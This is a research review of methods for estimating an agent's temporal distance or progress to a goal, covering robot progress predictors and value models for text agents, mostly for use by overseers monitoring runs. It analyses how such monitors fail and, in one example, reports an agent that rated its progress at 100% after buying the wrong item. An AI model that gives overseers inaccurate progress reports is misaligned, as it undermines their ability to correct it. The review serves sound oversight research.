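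On three simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent trained on step counts solved only the easiest, moving the gripper to a given point, while Akella's method solved all three. For two states 5 steps apart, the method's predicted probability was highest at 5 steps, and for two states 10 steps apart, it was highest at 10 to 12. Akella calls the predictions well calibrated, but the checks don't include a goal with two very different arrival times, where a distribution would help most. The method also had only 21 outputs, the last of which covered every longer time, so its prediction would stay in that last category for nearly all of a 500-step task.

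*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on which *ChronoSRL* builds, gets the distribution from the hazard h(t), the probability that the agent reaches the goal at step t if it hasn't done so before. The probability that the run is still unfinished after step t is then

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

For the build, the hazard is 0.5 at step 2, 1 at step 20, and 0 at every other step before step 20. A hazard model can learn from recordings that stop early. If every recording lasted 10 steps, a network trained on step counts would learn only from the fast builds and predict 2. The hazard model counts each unfinished recording as evidence that arrival takes more than 10 steps, so it learns that half the builds are still running at step 10, but not when they will finish.

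An overseer can use the survival curve to judge whether a run is unusually late. A build still unfinished after 12 steps has passed the average of 11, but half of all builds are unfinished at that point. One still unfinished after 21 steps has taken longer than any build in the data.

There is some evidence that such predictions are accurate. In two mazes, the discounted waiting time that *ChronoSRL* predicted had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the waiting time the agent experienced. But this again compares single numbers, so it doesn't show that the predicted distributions had the right shape. *ChronoSRL* predicts only 1,000 steps ahead. It also failed on robot-arm tasks where the goal was the position of an object that rarely moved, because few recordings showed any progress towards such a goal.

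### Many end states that count as success

Most of the methods so far take one recorded state as the goal. The recorded state of a finished migration includes log times, temporary files and row order, all of which will differ in another equally good migration. If both end states are absorbing, the distance from one to the other is infinite. An overseer who measures distance to a single example of finished work could therefore see a large distance when the agent succeeds.

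Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) observed this in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* with a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube. The full state included the cube, the arm's joints, the gripper and various speeds. They trained a distance on exact end states and followed it through a successful run. It stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube reached its target. The agent trained with that distance still succeeded in 65% of its attempts, so once again a decent success rate was little evidence of how well the distance measured progress.

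Their remedy starts from the fact that when a run reaches a state, it also reaches every set of states that contains it. A query q, a list of zeros and ones, marks the variables that matter. The mismatch between a state s and an example goal g is then

$$d_q(s,g)=\frac{1}{\lVert q\rVert_0}\sum_i q_i\,(s_i-g_i)^2,$$

where ‖q‖₀ is the number of marked variables, and the agent succeeds when the mismatch is small enough. (This mismatch only defines success. The network still has to learn the number of steps.) During training, the program pairs recorded states with random queries. Afterwards a user can choose a query, such as the cube's position alone, without retraining the model. With that query, the learned distance fell as the cube approached its target, and closely matched the distance from a model trained only on the cube's position. The comparison covers a single run.

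Success rates are available for many more runs. Across five manipulation tasks and five learning methods, goal sets raised the average from 24.5% to 55.0%, compared with 60.6% for models trained only on the relevant variables. In mazes where a point had to reach a position, the state contained nothing irrelevant and the average barely changed. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the success rates of two of the five methods fell from 82% to 54% and from 61% to 30%, evidently because learning to answer many queries hurts performance on the one the user needs.

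Taking the smallest distance to several examples doesn't solve the problem when chance decides which end state the run reaches. Suppose the last step of the migration produces one of two acceptable file formats with equal odds. With γ = 0.9, the distance from Migrated to each format is equivalent to 7.6 steps, because the run misses that format half the time. The distance to the set of both formats is 1 step.

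Queries also need a state made up of named variables, so they can't express a goal such as "all the tests pass" unless somebody adds the test results as a variable. Vélez García and colleagues expect that images or language would need learned substitutes for the variables, and warn that the model may not learn queries that the recordings rarely support.

### Subtasks in any order

Suppose a migration has two independent parts, converting the records and creating user accounts, which take 5 steps each. In every training recording, the agent converted the records first. User accounts appear only late in each recording, so the model may learn to associate them with a nearly finished job. If an agent creates the accounts first, the model may estimate a distance close to 0 when 5 steps remain. A method that places unfamiliar states far away would instead overestimate the distance.

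Recordings in both orders would fix this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly as subtasks are added. Ten independent subtasks can be finished or unfinished in 1,024 combinations, and runs that always follow the same order pass through only 11 of them.

A program can avoid this dependence on recordings by following a written specification. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Their example is an agent that has to collect two keys in any order:

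$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{keyA} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{keyB},$$

where F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The program splits the formula into its parts and updates the status of each part after every step. A part is true if it holds however the run continues, false if it fails however the run continues, and otherwise open.

| Keys collected | Eventually key A | Eventually key B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
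| None | open | open | open |
| Only A | true | open | open |
| Only B | open | true | open |
| A and B | true | true | true |

Because the tracker follows the run's history, it can also check rules that can't be checked using only a distance from the current state. In the data migration, the risky route breaks the rule "no migration until there is a backup" at its first step, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

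This method is less general because somebody has to write the formula before the run starts, along with a labelling function that determines, for each state, whether the agent has each key. For a software task, that function could take about as much work to write as the graders in the first section. Computing time is a smaller problem, though in the worst case it grows with the square of the run's length and doubles with each extra level of the formula. Brindise and colleagues prove that the statuses are logically valid and give small worked examples, but don't test the tracker on trained agents.

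A subtask can also stay open after it becomes impossible, because the definition considers every continuation that can be written down, including ones the environment doesn't allow. If key B is destroyed, "eventually key B" stays open until the run ends. The tracker doesn't measure effort either, so an uncollected key could be 2 steps away or 200. A monitor could sum the learned distances for all open subtasks, but the total would be too high when subtasks share work, as when both keys are in the same distant room.

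### Equally far, in different directions

Even a correct distance doesn't indicate what the agent should do next. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that moves left or right along a line of whole numbers. The best achievable value depends only on |s − g|, the number of steps between the agent and the goal. Goals one step to the left and one step to the right both have a distance of 1, but they require opposite actions.

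They call a compressed description of a goal action-sufficient if an agent that knows its own state and the description would learn nothing more about the best action from the full goal. On the line, the signed difference s − g is action-sufficient, but the distance |s − g| isn't, even though it is enough to compute the value exactly.

To test how much this matters, Hyeon and colleagues gave a robot's low-level controller perfect intermediate goals in several cube-moving tasks, so that planning errors couldn't affect the result. Controllers succeeded much less often when their goal descriptions came from learning values than when they came from learning actions. Yet the values rose reliably along optimal runs, so they would have looked like a good progress signal.

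The problem matters to an overseer when two runs are on different branches. Two agents may each be five steps from finishing, one because it still has to write a test and the other because it has to reverse a change. A hint that helps one could mislead the other.

Distances to several reference points can separate such cases. On the number line, 3 and −3 are equally far from 0, but they are 7 and 13 steps from 10. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) extend this idea to every state, describing a goal by its distance from each one. They prove that this description contains enough information to choose the best action. A complete list is impractical in a large environment, so in practice they use a short learned vector, to which the proof doesn't apply. This vector improved control across 20 robot tasks, but the distances themselves may not explain the improvement, since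 random codes worked as well as distances to landmarks in the experiment by Sakib and colleagues.

A monitor could apply the same idea with a few waypoints, such as a finished backup or a passing test suite. Someone would have to choose them, and each extra distance estimate would add its own errors. Waypoints are also misleading when successful runs can skip them.

### When a rise in distance is a warning

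A simple alarm would go off whenever the distance failed to fall. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, the learned distance fell after 81.41% of a sample of recorded steps from PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block into place. At that rate, the alarm would go off about 93 times in a 500-step run. Some of these steps were probably detours and others estimation errors, but the paper has no true distances to tell them apart.

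Undoing a mistake is the detour most likely to confuse a monitor. Suppose an agent at Backed-up loads the data in the wrong format, removes it, loads it correctly and finishes. The correct distance goes from 2 to 3, then to 2, 1 and 0, so it rises at the mistake and falls at the repair. But the badly loaded data may look much like a successful migration. If the learned distance doesn't distinguish the two, it would go from 2 to 1, back to 2, and then to 1 and 0. It would fall at the mistake and rise when the agent removed the bad data, so an overseer who stopped the agent at the rise would interrupt the repair.

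Gathering information looks like waste if the model's description of the state leaves out what the agent knows, because reading a log takes a step without bringing the agent any closer to the goal. If the description includes the agent's knowledge, reading a useful log lowers the distance. A log can also raise the distance, for example by revealing twice as many tables as the agent expected. The overseer should then revise the schedule, but has no reason to stop the agent.

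Whether a detour shows up also depends on the kind of distance. If the recorded agents always spent nine extra steps checking the backup, the behavioural distance already includes those steps and falls by one at each of them. The optimal distance excludes them as unnecessary, so the detour shows up. A rise in the behavioural distance is therefore more unusual than a rise in the optimal distance, and it means that similar agents have needed longer from the new state than from the previous one.

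To separate bad choices from bad luck, a monitor can measure the distance once more, after the agent has chosen an action but before the outcome is known. Let d be the lowest achievable average number of steps, and let d(s, a) be the same average if the agent takes action a first. For a step from s to s′,

$$1+d(s')-d(s)=\underbrace{d(s,a)-d(s)}_{\text{choice}}+\underbrace{1+d(s')-d(s,a)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

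The choice term is never negative, and the luck term averages zero. When an agent at Backed-up begins the nine unnecessary steps, the choice term is 11 − 2 = 9. When a build turns out to be slow, the entire jump in distance is luck. A large choice term is a reason to intervene, but a large luck term usually isn't. These terms follow from the definitions, but using them requires distances accurate to within a few steps, and the learned distances in the earlier sections were rarely that accurate over long tasks.

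A cruder rule is to wait about as long as a normal detour lasts before reacting to a rise in the estimated distance. An overseer who knew that backup checks take ten steps could ignore any shorter rise, but would be ten steps slower to notice a real failure.

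## How well do progress predictors trained on demonstrations work across tasks?

Most of the distances discussed so far are measured from an agent's state to a goal state. A progress predictor instead estimates from a video or other recording how much of a task is done, usually as a fraction between 0 and 1. Some predictors take the goal as a written instruction, and one was trained on more than a million recordings, so they come closer than anything else to a single model that can track progress on any task. Nearly all of them are for robots. To convert the fraction to a temporal distance, an overseer has to know roughly how long the task takes, because an estimate of 0.5 leaves 20 steps in a 40-step task and 2,000 in a 4,000-step one.

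### The time between two frames

The basic method needs only recordings of successful or expert behaviour. A network takes two frames from the same recording and learns to predict how many steps separate them, with a negative number if the second frame came earlier. *Learning About Progress From Experts* (Bruce, Anand and colleagues, 2023) applied this to NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 30,000 actions to finish. Its method, Explore Like Experts, learned from about 184 million recorded steps by ten of the best players on a public server. The recordings show the screen but not the players' actions.

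Some of the training pairs were as much as 10,000 steps apart, so the network predicts a signed logarithm of the gap between positions i and j:

$$y_{ij} = \operatorname{sgn}(j-i)\,\log(1+|j-i|).$$

This compresses long gaps, but it also changes what the network learns when the gap varies. For the software build that takes either 2 or 20 steps, the average of the logarithms converts back to 6.9 steps, not the true average of 11.

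NetHack can display a timer on the screen. When the timer was visible, the network fitted the training data much better because it relied almost entirely on the timer. Such a network would predict progress even for an agent walking in circles. Bruce and colleagues therefore blanked out the timer, and the predictions then depended on features such as the dungeon level, the character's experience and newly revealed parts of the map.

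Even so, only about 55% of predictions fell within 50% of the true gap, or between 500 and 1,500 steps for a gap of 1,000. Predictions measured from the first frame of the game were especially noisy, so the method looks back only eight steps at a time. Adding up these short estimates gives a steadier curve that indicates how far the agent has progressed, but the sum has no end point, so it can't indicate how much remains.

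Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, provide an end point by dividing the gap by the length of the recording. For frames u and v of a recording with T frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Training uses short gaps more often than long ones, so that the network learns to notice small advances. The predictions for consecutive frames should add up to about 1 over a complete run.

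The network is trained only on successful demonstrations, and its only examples of lost progress are pairs of frames in reverse order. These pairs are a rough substitute for real failures, few of which look like a success played backwards, but they help. When the network was trained without them, it rated failed grasps as partial success, and robots trained on its estimates did much worse on two tasks where failed grasps are common.

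The direct evidence on failed runs is two example curves. In one, a robot arm grasps a ball but never lifts it, and the progress estimate levels off partway. In the other, the arm makes the motion of opening a window without touching the handle, and the estimate stays low. Both are encouraging, but two examples are too few to show how often the predictor is accurate on failed runs.

Liu and colleagues also describe a weakness on tasks with back-and-forth motion. A hand reaching towards a drawer can look the same as a hand withdrawing from it. If the reaching frame is 4 steps from the end and the withdrawing frame is 1 step away, a network that sees single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames. A software agent that returns to the same screen between subtasks would cause the same problem.

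### Ordering shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, tried to predict progress without any training. Their method, Generative Value Learning, gives a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) 30 frames of a robot video and has it estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to give steadily rising percentages whether the robot had succeeded or failed. To make the model rely on what each frame shows, they shuffled all the frames except the first, which stays in place to show which way time runs.

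The answers are scored by value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is easy to compute for hundreds of tasks because it requires only successful videos, without labels. Most later work on progress predictors reports it or a close variant.

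Like the ranking test of Ziarko and colleagues, the score measures how closely the estimates follow the order of the steps, so a correct predictor can score lower than a step counter. For the agent that loads the data in the wrong format and then repairs the mistake, a predictor that reproduced the true distances (2, 3, 2, 1 and 0) would have a correlation of only 0.82. The score also ignores the size of the estimates. A predictor whose estimates rose from 1% to 30% over a successful run could get a perfect score, even though an overseer reading the final estimate would think most of the work remained.

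Ma and colleagues also use the correlation to detect failures, reasoning that the frames of a run full of stalls and repeated attempts are hard to put back in order. In six simulated tasks where the robot succeeded about half the time, they classed a run as successful if its correlation was above 0.5. This was right for 71% of runs, compared with 62% when they asked the model whether the robot had succeeded. When the frames weren't shuffled, the correlations for successful and failed runs were similar. The test would probably miss a robot that moved smoothly to the wrong place, since those frames are easy to order.

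### Learning from runs that fail

Successful demonstrations are easy to label, because frame t of T can get the label t/T. The last frame of a failed run shouldn't get a 1, and the correct label isn't recorded. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) handles this with comparisons. Its model, Robometer, takes an instruction and two videos and learns to pick the video in which the instruction is carried out better. Some pairs contain a success and a failed attempt at the same task. Others contain a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task, or a normal video and a copy that runs partly backwards.

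The same network also learns to predict t/T on successful demonstrations, so the comparisons can influence its progress estimates. It receives only eight frames from every video, so it can't use video length as a sign of quality.

To find out what each ingredient contributes, Liang and colleagues trained three versions and tested them on recordings from three universities that were not in the training data:

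| Training | Correlation with time, successful runs | Ranking of failed, partial and successful runs | Average final estimate, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, 0.31 means that 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation with time is almost the same in all three rows, so the effect of failures isn't visible in that column.

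Comparisons alone, without any failed runs, accounted for most of the improvement. Real failures added more in a smaller experiment on simulated tasks, where comparisons raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74 and failed runs raised it to 0.92. The failures in both the training and test data came from adding random noise to the robot's actions. That similarity may explain the larger gain, and it suggests that training failures should resemble the ones an overseer expects to meet.

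With all the training data, the predicted progress of failed runs still ends only 0.32 below that of successful runs on average (last column). Some failed runs did get most of the way, so the gap shouldn't be 1. But a gap this small makes it hard to set a single alarm threshold that works on every task.

*PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimated distance to the goal to learn from successes and failures. A small network maps the current view and the goal view to two points, and the straight-line distance between them estimates how many blocks of actions are left. Part of the training is a temporal-difference update that favours the better recorded outcomes. Another part trains the distance to match the actual time between two moments in a run, which pulls the estimate towards the behavioural distance.

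A failed run supplies true distances to the state where it ended, as in hindsight relabelling. A contrastive loss pushes these endings away from the successful endings of the same task. To measure progress on a failed run, the program uses a running average of successful endings as the goal.

A straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so the field cannot show that a step is hard to undo. The measured results are success rates of robots trained with the field, and the evidence on the estimates themselves is a few curves. In one curve, for a robot putting blocks into a bucket, the estimate rises, drops sharply when a block slips from the gripper, and rises again as the robot recovers.

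### Counting completed steps

The label t/T can misstate progress even on successful runs, because it measures time spent rather than work done. The data migration takes three steps, or twelve with the nine extra steps of checking the backup. The agent reaches Backed-up after the first step in both runs, but the label there is 0.33 in the quick run and 0.08 in the slow one. By the end of the check, the label is 0.83, although the agent has still only made a backup. *R2VLM* (2026) argues for counting completed steps of the task instead of elapsed time. By that measure, the agent is one third done in both runs, before and after the check.

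Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, build their progress labels this way. They divide each task into P phases and average the share of each phase that is done. If n₁ of the N₁ steps in the first phase are complete and still valid, and so on for the other phases, then

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{n_1}{N_1}+\frac{n_2}{N_2}+\dots+\frac{n_P}{N_P}\right).$$

Waiting and retrying don't raise the number. If the robot undoes an earlier step, for example by dropping an object it had placed, that step no longer counts, so the number falls. Failed runs therefore have well-defined labels, which they lack under t/T.

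The measure also has drawbacks. Steps can differ greatly in length, so half the steps may not take half the time. In the data migration, Start and Lost would both get 0 because neither has any valid steps, even though only one of them can still succeed. Someone also has to define the steps for every training task, but the trained model needs only the instruction and the frames so far.

The dataset contains 124,354 runs of a single robot policy on 85 tasks, about 70% of them failures. For 29,500 simulated runs on 50 tasks, Zhao and colleagues labelled what went wrong, which conditions the robot left unmet, and whether it recovered. A vision-language model drafted these labels, which agreed with a human reference 82% of the time, while people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

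A model trained on these labels had an average progress error of 0.096 on test runs. Robometer, which was not trained on the new data, had an error of 0.34. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 if the true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Robometer's error is partly due to a different definition of progress, since it learned from t/T and the test counted steps. The new model also had the advantage of training on other runs of the same 50 tasks.

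Adding the labels for what went wrong did not improve the progress estimates. A version trained to predict only progress and final success had a slightly lower error, 0.086. Both versions learned from failed runs, so the comparison is not evidence against including them. It suggests that an overseer doesn't need a diagnosis of every mistake if they only want to know how far along a run is.

### Watching a run for stalls and drops

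Using a progress estimate as a monitor requires a rule for when to raise an alarm. Liang and colleagues looked for irregularities in Robometer's estimates during a run. They tested this on 100 runs of a real robot arm across seven tasks, in scenes outside the training data. They used no examples from these tasks and tuned no threshold for them. Thirty runs succeeded and 70 failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as a spill, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early.

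Robometer's average score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, another trained progress model, and 0.48 for a monitor based on the robot policy's own uncertainty. Its scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana. The measure, which the paper calls F1, is evidently not the usual F1 score for detecting failures. Flagging all 100 runs would score 0.82 on the usual measure, but VLAC, a model that flagged successes and failures alike, got only 0.16 here. The reported score must therefore penalise false alarms heavily, which makes 0.81 more impressive than it would otherwise be.

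It counts each run once, however, so it doesn't measure how early the alarm came, and an alarm is of little use to an overseer after the water has spilled. A simple time limit might also catch many of the stalled runs.

A fixed rule for detecting stalls is hard to set because normal progress is uneven. A robot may make no progress for several seconds while it lines up a grasp, then make a lot at once. *Reflex* (2026) checks for stagnation by comparing a run's recent progress with that of slow but successful episodes. Suppose those episodes gain at least 0.03 over 50 steps. A run that gains 0.04 is acceptable even if that is well below average, but a run that gains 0.01 deserves attention.

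The check needs task data in the form of successful episodes to compare with. It also works only if predicted progress levels off when the robot stalls. A predictor that has learned to track elapsed time would keep rising, and the check would miss the stall. The check would also miss a run that advances steadily towards the wrong result, unless the predictor's output reflected the mistake.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 11 of 12 failure events in simulation and 15 of 18 on a real robot. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the real-robot detection rate is wide, from about 59% to 96%. Judging the monitor also requires the number of false alarms, since a monitor that interrupted every run would detect all 18 failures.

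Liang and colleagues point out that a model that gives warnings based on video cannot sense forces or how firm a grip is, so it may detect a slipping object only once the slip is visible. It processes only a sample of frames, which may leave out an important event early in a long task. It is also not trained to recognise dangerous states, so a robot could score well while doing something unsafe.

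### What carries over to a new task

Explore Like Experts and TimeRewarder are general methods, but each trained model is specific to its game or task. TimeRewarder trained a separate network for each of ten simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task. On new successful videos of the same tasks, the correlation between estimated progress and time was between 0.89 and 1.00. For three of the tasks, it also tested training on only one robot demonstration and 20 videos of a person doing the same task. Robots trained on the resulting estimates did much better than with either source alone. This reduces the number of robot demonstrations needed, but someone still has to film the task.

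PF-RL also needs examples of success. Qing and colleagues trained the field on nine tasks and held out a tenth. Robots learned the held-out task faster with the field than with a network that predicts progress directly, so some of the earlier training evidently carried over. But the field needed a few successes on the new task to define the goal it measures distance to, and it kept learning from that task throughout. An overseer who wants to follow the first attempt at a new task would not have those successes.

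Generative Value Learning can run on any task immediately, though its estimates may be poor. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, its median correlation with time was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 with one worked example of the task. When Liang and colleagues ran the method with GPT-5 mini on their own test recordings, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.94 for Robometer. Both language models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how well prompting would work today.

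Robometer has the best evidence of working on new tasks without new demonstrations. Its ranking score of 0.64 comes from scenes, camera angles and some robots that were not in its training data, and the failure-detection test also used new scenes. The tasks were everyday manipulation, such as pouring, stirring and moving objects, and were much like those in its training set, so the results show transfer within a broad family of tasks.

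The ranking gets worse when the recordings differ more from the training data. On RoboFAC, a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's ranking score was 0.44 without further training and 0.80 after training on that collection. An ordinary vision-language model trained on the same collection scored only 0.10, despite a correlation with time of 0.73. Robometer's broad training therefore helped a lot, but data from the new setting still nearly doubled its score.

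Results were similar in the simulated runs of Zhao and colleagues. At the end of a run, Robometer distinguished success from failure with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.995 for the model trained on those tasks. Unlike the progress error, this comparison doesn't depend on how one defines progress. But the data were split by run rather than by task, so the result doesn't show how well the specialised model would do on a task outside the 50 it was trained on.

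The wording of the goal also affects the estimates. Liang and colleagues show Robometer's progress estimates for a robot making coffee, which involves inserting a pod, closing a lid and placing a cup. With a brief instruction, the estimate tended to level off and sometimes fell, although the robot was doing the task correctly. With a detailed instruction, it rose consistently. A person who gives an agent a long job in one sentence might therefore think it has stalled when it hasn't. They would have to spell out the stages to avoid this, but for some jobs, working out the stages is part of the agent's task.

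## Can a distance to the goal be learned for agents that work in text?

A distance to the goal can probably be learned for agents that work in text. As of December 2026, however, no published system appears to train a contrastive or quasimetric distance over the states of a language-model agent and use it to follow the agent's progress. Researchers have instead trained models to estimate related quantities, such as the probability of success, mostly to help agents choose better actions. Robot researchers can start from camera images and control steps of equal length, but for an agent that reads, writes and calls software tools, researchers must first decide what counts as a state, a goal and a step.

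### States, goals and steps in text

A text agent's state consists of the files, web pages and databases it works with, plus its transcript, which records everything it has read and written during the run. A monitor often has access only to the transcript. If someone changes a file that the agent relies on, the agent may be further from finishing even though its transcript hasn't changed.

One standard approach is to treat the whole history as the state, as Hong, Dragan and Levine do in *Planning without Search* (2025). But a transcript only grows, so an agent can never return to an earlier state, and the distance back to one is infinite. Two runs also almost never pass through the same state, so a program can't stitch their recordings together. For states to recur, the encoder (the part of a model that turns a state into a vector) has to discard some details, which may include those that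 determine how much work is left.

A text agent's goal is an instruction, which many different end states may satisfy. In work with robots, Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to match states to instructions mainly teaches it to tell tasks apart. Tasks are even easier to tell apart from transcripts, because a transcript usually begins with the instruction.

Drawing some negatives from the same recording should help here too, possibly even with details that change slowly. On Rubik's Cube, nothing stays constant for a whole run, but each move leaves much of the puzzle unchanged. Ziarko and colleagues found that a simple count of matching parts could classify pairs of states with 90% accuracy in the more shuffled part of a run. Their method still improved the distances. A code repository also changes slowly, since most edits affect only a few lines.

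Steps are uneven as well. One tool call may list a directory, and the next may run a script that rewrites a thousand files.

### Scoring possible outcomes

Hong and colleagues make states comparable by summarising them. A language model condenses the history into a short description, for example that the agent searched for a variety pack of chips and found that most results were too expensive or contained dairy. GPT-3 then turns the description into a vector. The agent's plan for its next action also gets a vector, as does the goal, which is a similar description. A small network with two hidden layers takes the three vectors and outputs a value.

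The network learns by implicit Q-learning from recorded runs. The reward is 1 when the state is the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99, and each training goal is a random later state from the same run. Hong and colleagues interpret the output as the likelihood of reaching the goal, but the discount also lowers it when the goal takes more steps to reach.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) converts values of this kind into steps by taking the logarithm to base γ. The conversion doesn't give sensible distances here. In one illustration, a potential donor has a 40% chance of responding well to an appeal to a charity's credibility. That converts to 91 steps, although the dialogues had at most 10 turns. Discounting over 10 turns lowers the value by only about 10%, so a value of 0.4 must mostly reflect the chance that the donor won't respond well.

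It is also unclear how the network learns that an outcome is unlikely, because the training that Hong and colleagues describe uses only goals that the run reached. They don't compare the predicted likelihoods with how often the outcomes occurred.

When the agent is working, a language model writes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow from its plan. The network scores each one, and the agent can revise its plan after reading the scores. Hong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on a simulated online shop (WebShop), a game of hidden roles (Avalon), and the task of persuading a simulated person to donate up to $2:

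| Method | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason before acting | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Best method using search | 48% | 42% | $0.78 |
| Value network without goals | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Value network with goals | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

With 100 test runs per task, the value network's five-point lead over search in Avalon could be due to chance. But the network was much faster, taking 5 seconds per decision in WebShop compared with 46 for search.

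The version without goals, which gives the agent a single likelihood of overall success, did about as well as the plain prompt. An agent deciding what to do next evidently benefits more from scores for several named outcomes. An overseer might too, but the experiment doesn't test this. The method also needs a new network and new summarising prompts for each kind of task.

### The probability of success and its changes

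In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict, after each action, the probability that the run will succeed. They call this probability "promise" and its change from one action to the next "progress", and they train the model to get both right.

Neither promise nor progress measures how far the agent is from the goal. If the agent takes the careful course in the data migration, success is certain from the start, so promise is 1 at every state and progress is 0 at every step, even as the agent goes from three steps away to finished. For an agent that always skips the backup, promise starts at 0.9 and then becomes either 1 or 0. A correct estimate of promise would therefore show that data had been lost, which a learned distance might miss, but not how much work remains. If the agent behaves like the ones in the recordings, promise should stay level on average, so a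 flat curve doesn't mean that the agent has stalled.

One common way to get training labels is to run the agent to the end 16 times from the point after each action, and label the action 1 if any run succeeds. This label is closer to a test of reachability than an estimate of probability, because an action that leads to success 10% of the time would still get a 1 about 81% of the time. Xi and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning on complete runs, both successful and failed. In WebShop, their method needed about half as much generated text and led to better choices of action.

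They tested the model by using it to choose among actions proposed by a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. With the widest search, the agent succeeded on 76.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 54.5% for a baseline that trains each step on the run's final outcome. On a crafting game, the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%, and on a grid-world task the scores were almost equal.

There is much less evidence that the scores are useful for monitoring. In plots for two of the tasks, actions from successful runs tend to have higher scores than actions from failed ones. Xi and colleagues don't report how accurately a threshold would separate the two, or how early in a run it could do so. The runs were also short, with at most 6 rounds in WebShop and 20 in the other tasks.

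### Estimating progress in hindsight

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents RePro, a method that uses the agent's own estimates of its progress. At each step, the agent writes down what percentage of the task it has completed. After the run, it learns whether it succeeded and estimates the percentage again for every step. Training rewards the agent for actions followed by a rise in these retrospective estimates, and for estimates made during the run that agree with them.

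A pilot study suggested that hindsight was useful. Asking two language models to estimate their progress before each action lowered their average success in WebShop by about 5 points. Showing them past runs with progress estimates made in hindsight raised it by about 3 points. Past runs with random percentages also helped a little, so the estimates account for only part of that gain.

Full training with RePro raised average WebShop success by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison was with agents that also estimated their progress but didn't get the hindsight rewards. Ma, Zheng and colleagues also measured how much higher the progress estimates were in successful runs than in failed ones, in percentage points:

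| Model size | Baseline, live estimates | RePro, retrospective estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.86 | 6.37 |
| 3 billion | 1.11 | 31.62 |
| 7 billion | −0.01 | 19.34 |

The larger gaps don't show that RePro works as a live monitor, because the model already had the outcome when it made the estimates in the last column. Its prompt also specified that the last step of a successful run should be near 100. The calculation widens the gap further by filling in the missing steps of runs shorter than 15 steps with their last estimate, so a successful five-step purchase that ends near 100 counts as near 100 at 11 of the 15 positions. The comparison doesn't include RePro's live estimates, which are the only ones an overseer would have during the run.

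The baseline's live estimates were poor. For the smallest model, they rose almost in a straight line with time whether the run succeeded or failed. For the largest, the estimate barely changed on at least half of the steps in more than 99% of runs. RePro's estimates can also be wrong because the agent has misunderstood the task. In one run, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt it was meant to buy and rated its progress at 100%.

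### Describing the current stage

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) represents progress as a short description of the current stage, such as finding an object in a household task, rather than as a number. The agent keeps this description, the original request, the actions it has tried in this stage, the actions available to it and a few saved observations. It discards the rest of the transcript and writes a new description only when it judges the stage complete.

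To create training examples, a language model identifies which actions in a successful run were necessary for its success and describes the stage each belongs to. The environment is then used to check that these actions were necessary. In the training data, an agent's unproductive actions are replaced with the next action that advances the task.

A model with 8 billion parameters completed 81.0% of tasks across eight text environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model. It took 9.5 steps on average, while another model trained on the same recordings took 13.0. Much of the benefit came from improved training actions. In an experiment on household tasks, selecting and replacing actions raised success from 48.5% to 84.5% while the agent still read its full history. Switching to the compact state then raised success to 90.0% and halved the text the model read.

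An overseer would probably find the stage description easier to interpret than a percentage, but it doesn't show how many stages remain because the model predicts only the current one. The list of attempted actions might be a better sign of trouble, since it grows while the agent stays in the same stage, but Jiang and colleagues don't test it for this purpose. They trained only on successful runs and acknowledge that the agent may adapt poorly to rare failures.

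### Predicting the steps left in a proof

The closest thing to a temporal distance over text comes from mathematics. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs one step at a time and shows which statements remain to be proved. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict from these statements how many steps are left.

The average error was 3.15 steps when the model received both the remaining statements and the steps taken so far, and 5.08 when it received only the remaining statements. For proofs longer than 20 steps, the average errors were 5.05 and 8.45. George and colleagues think the earlier steps help because they show the strategy of the proof. They also show how many steps have passed, which may account for some of the improvement.

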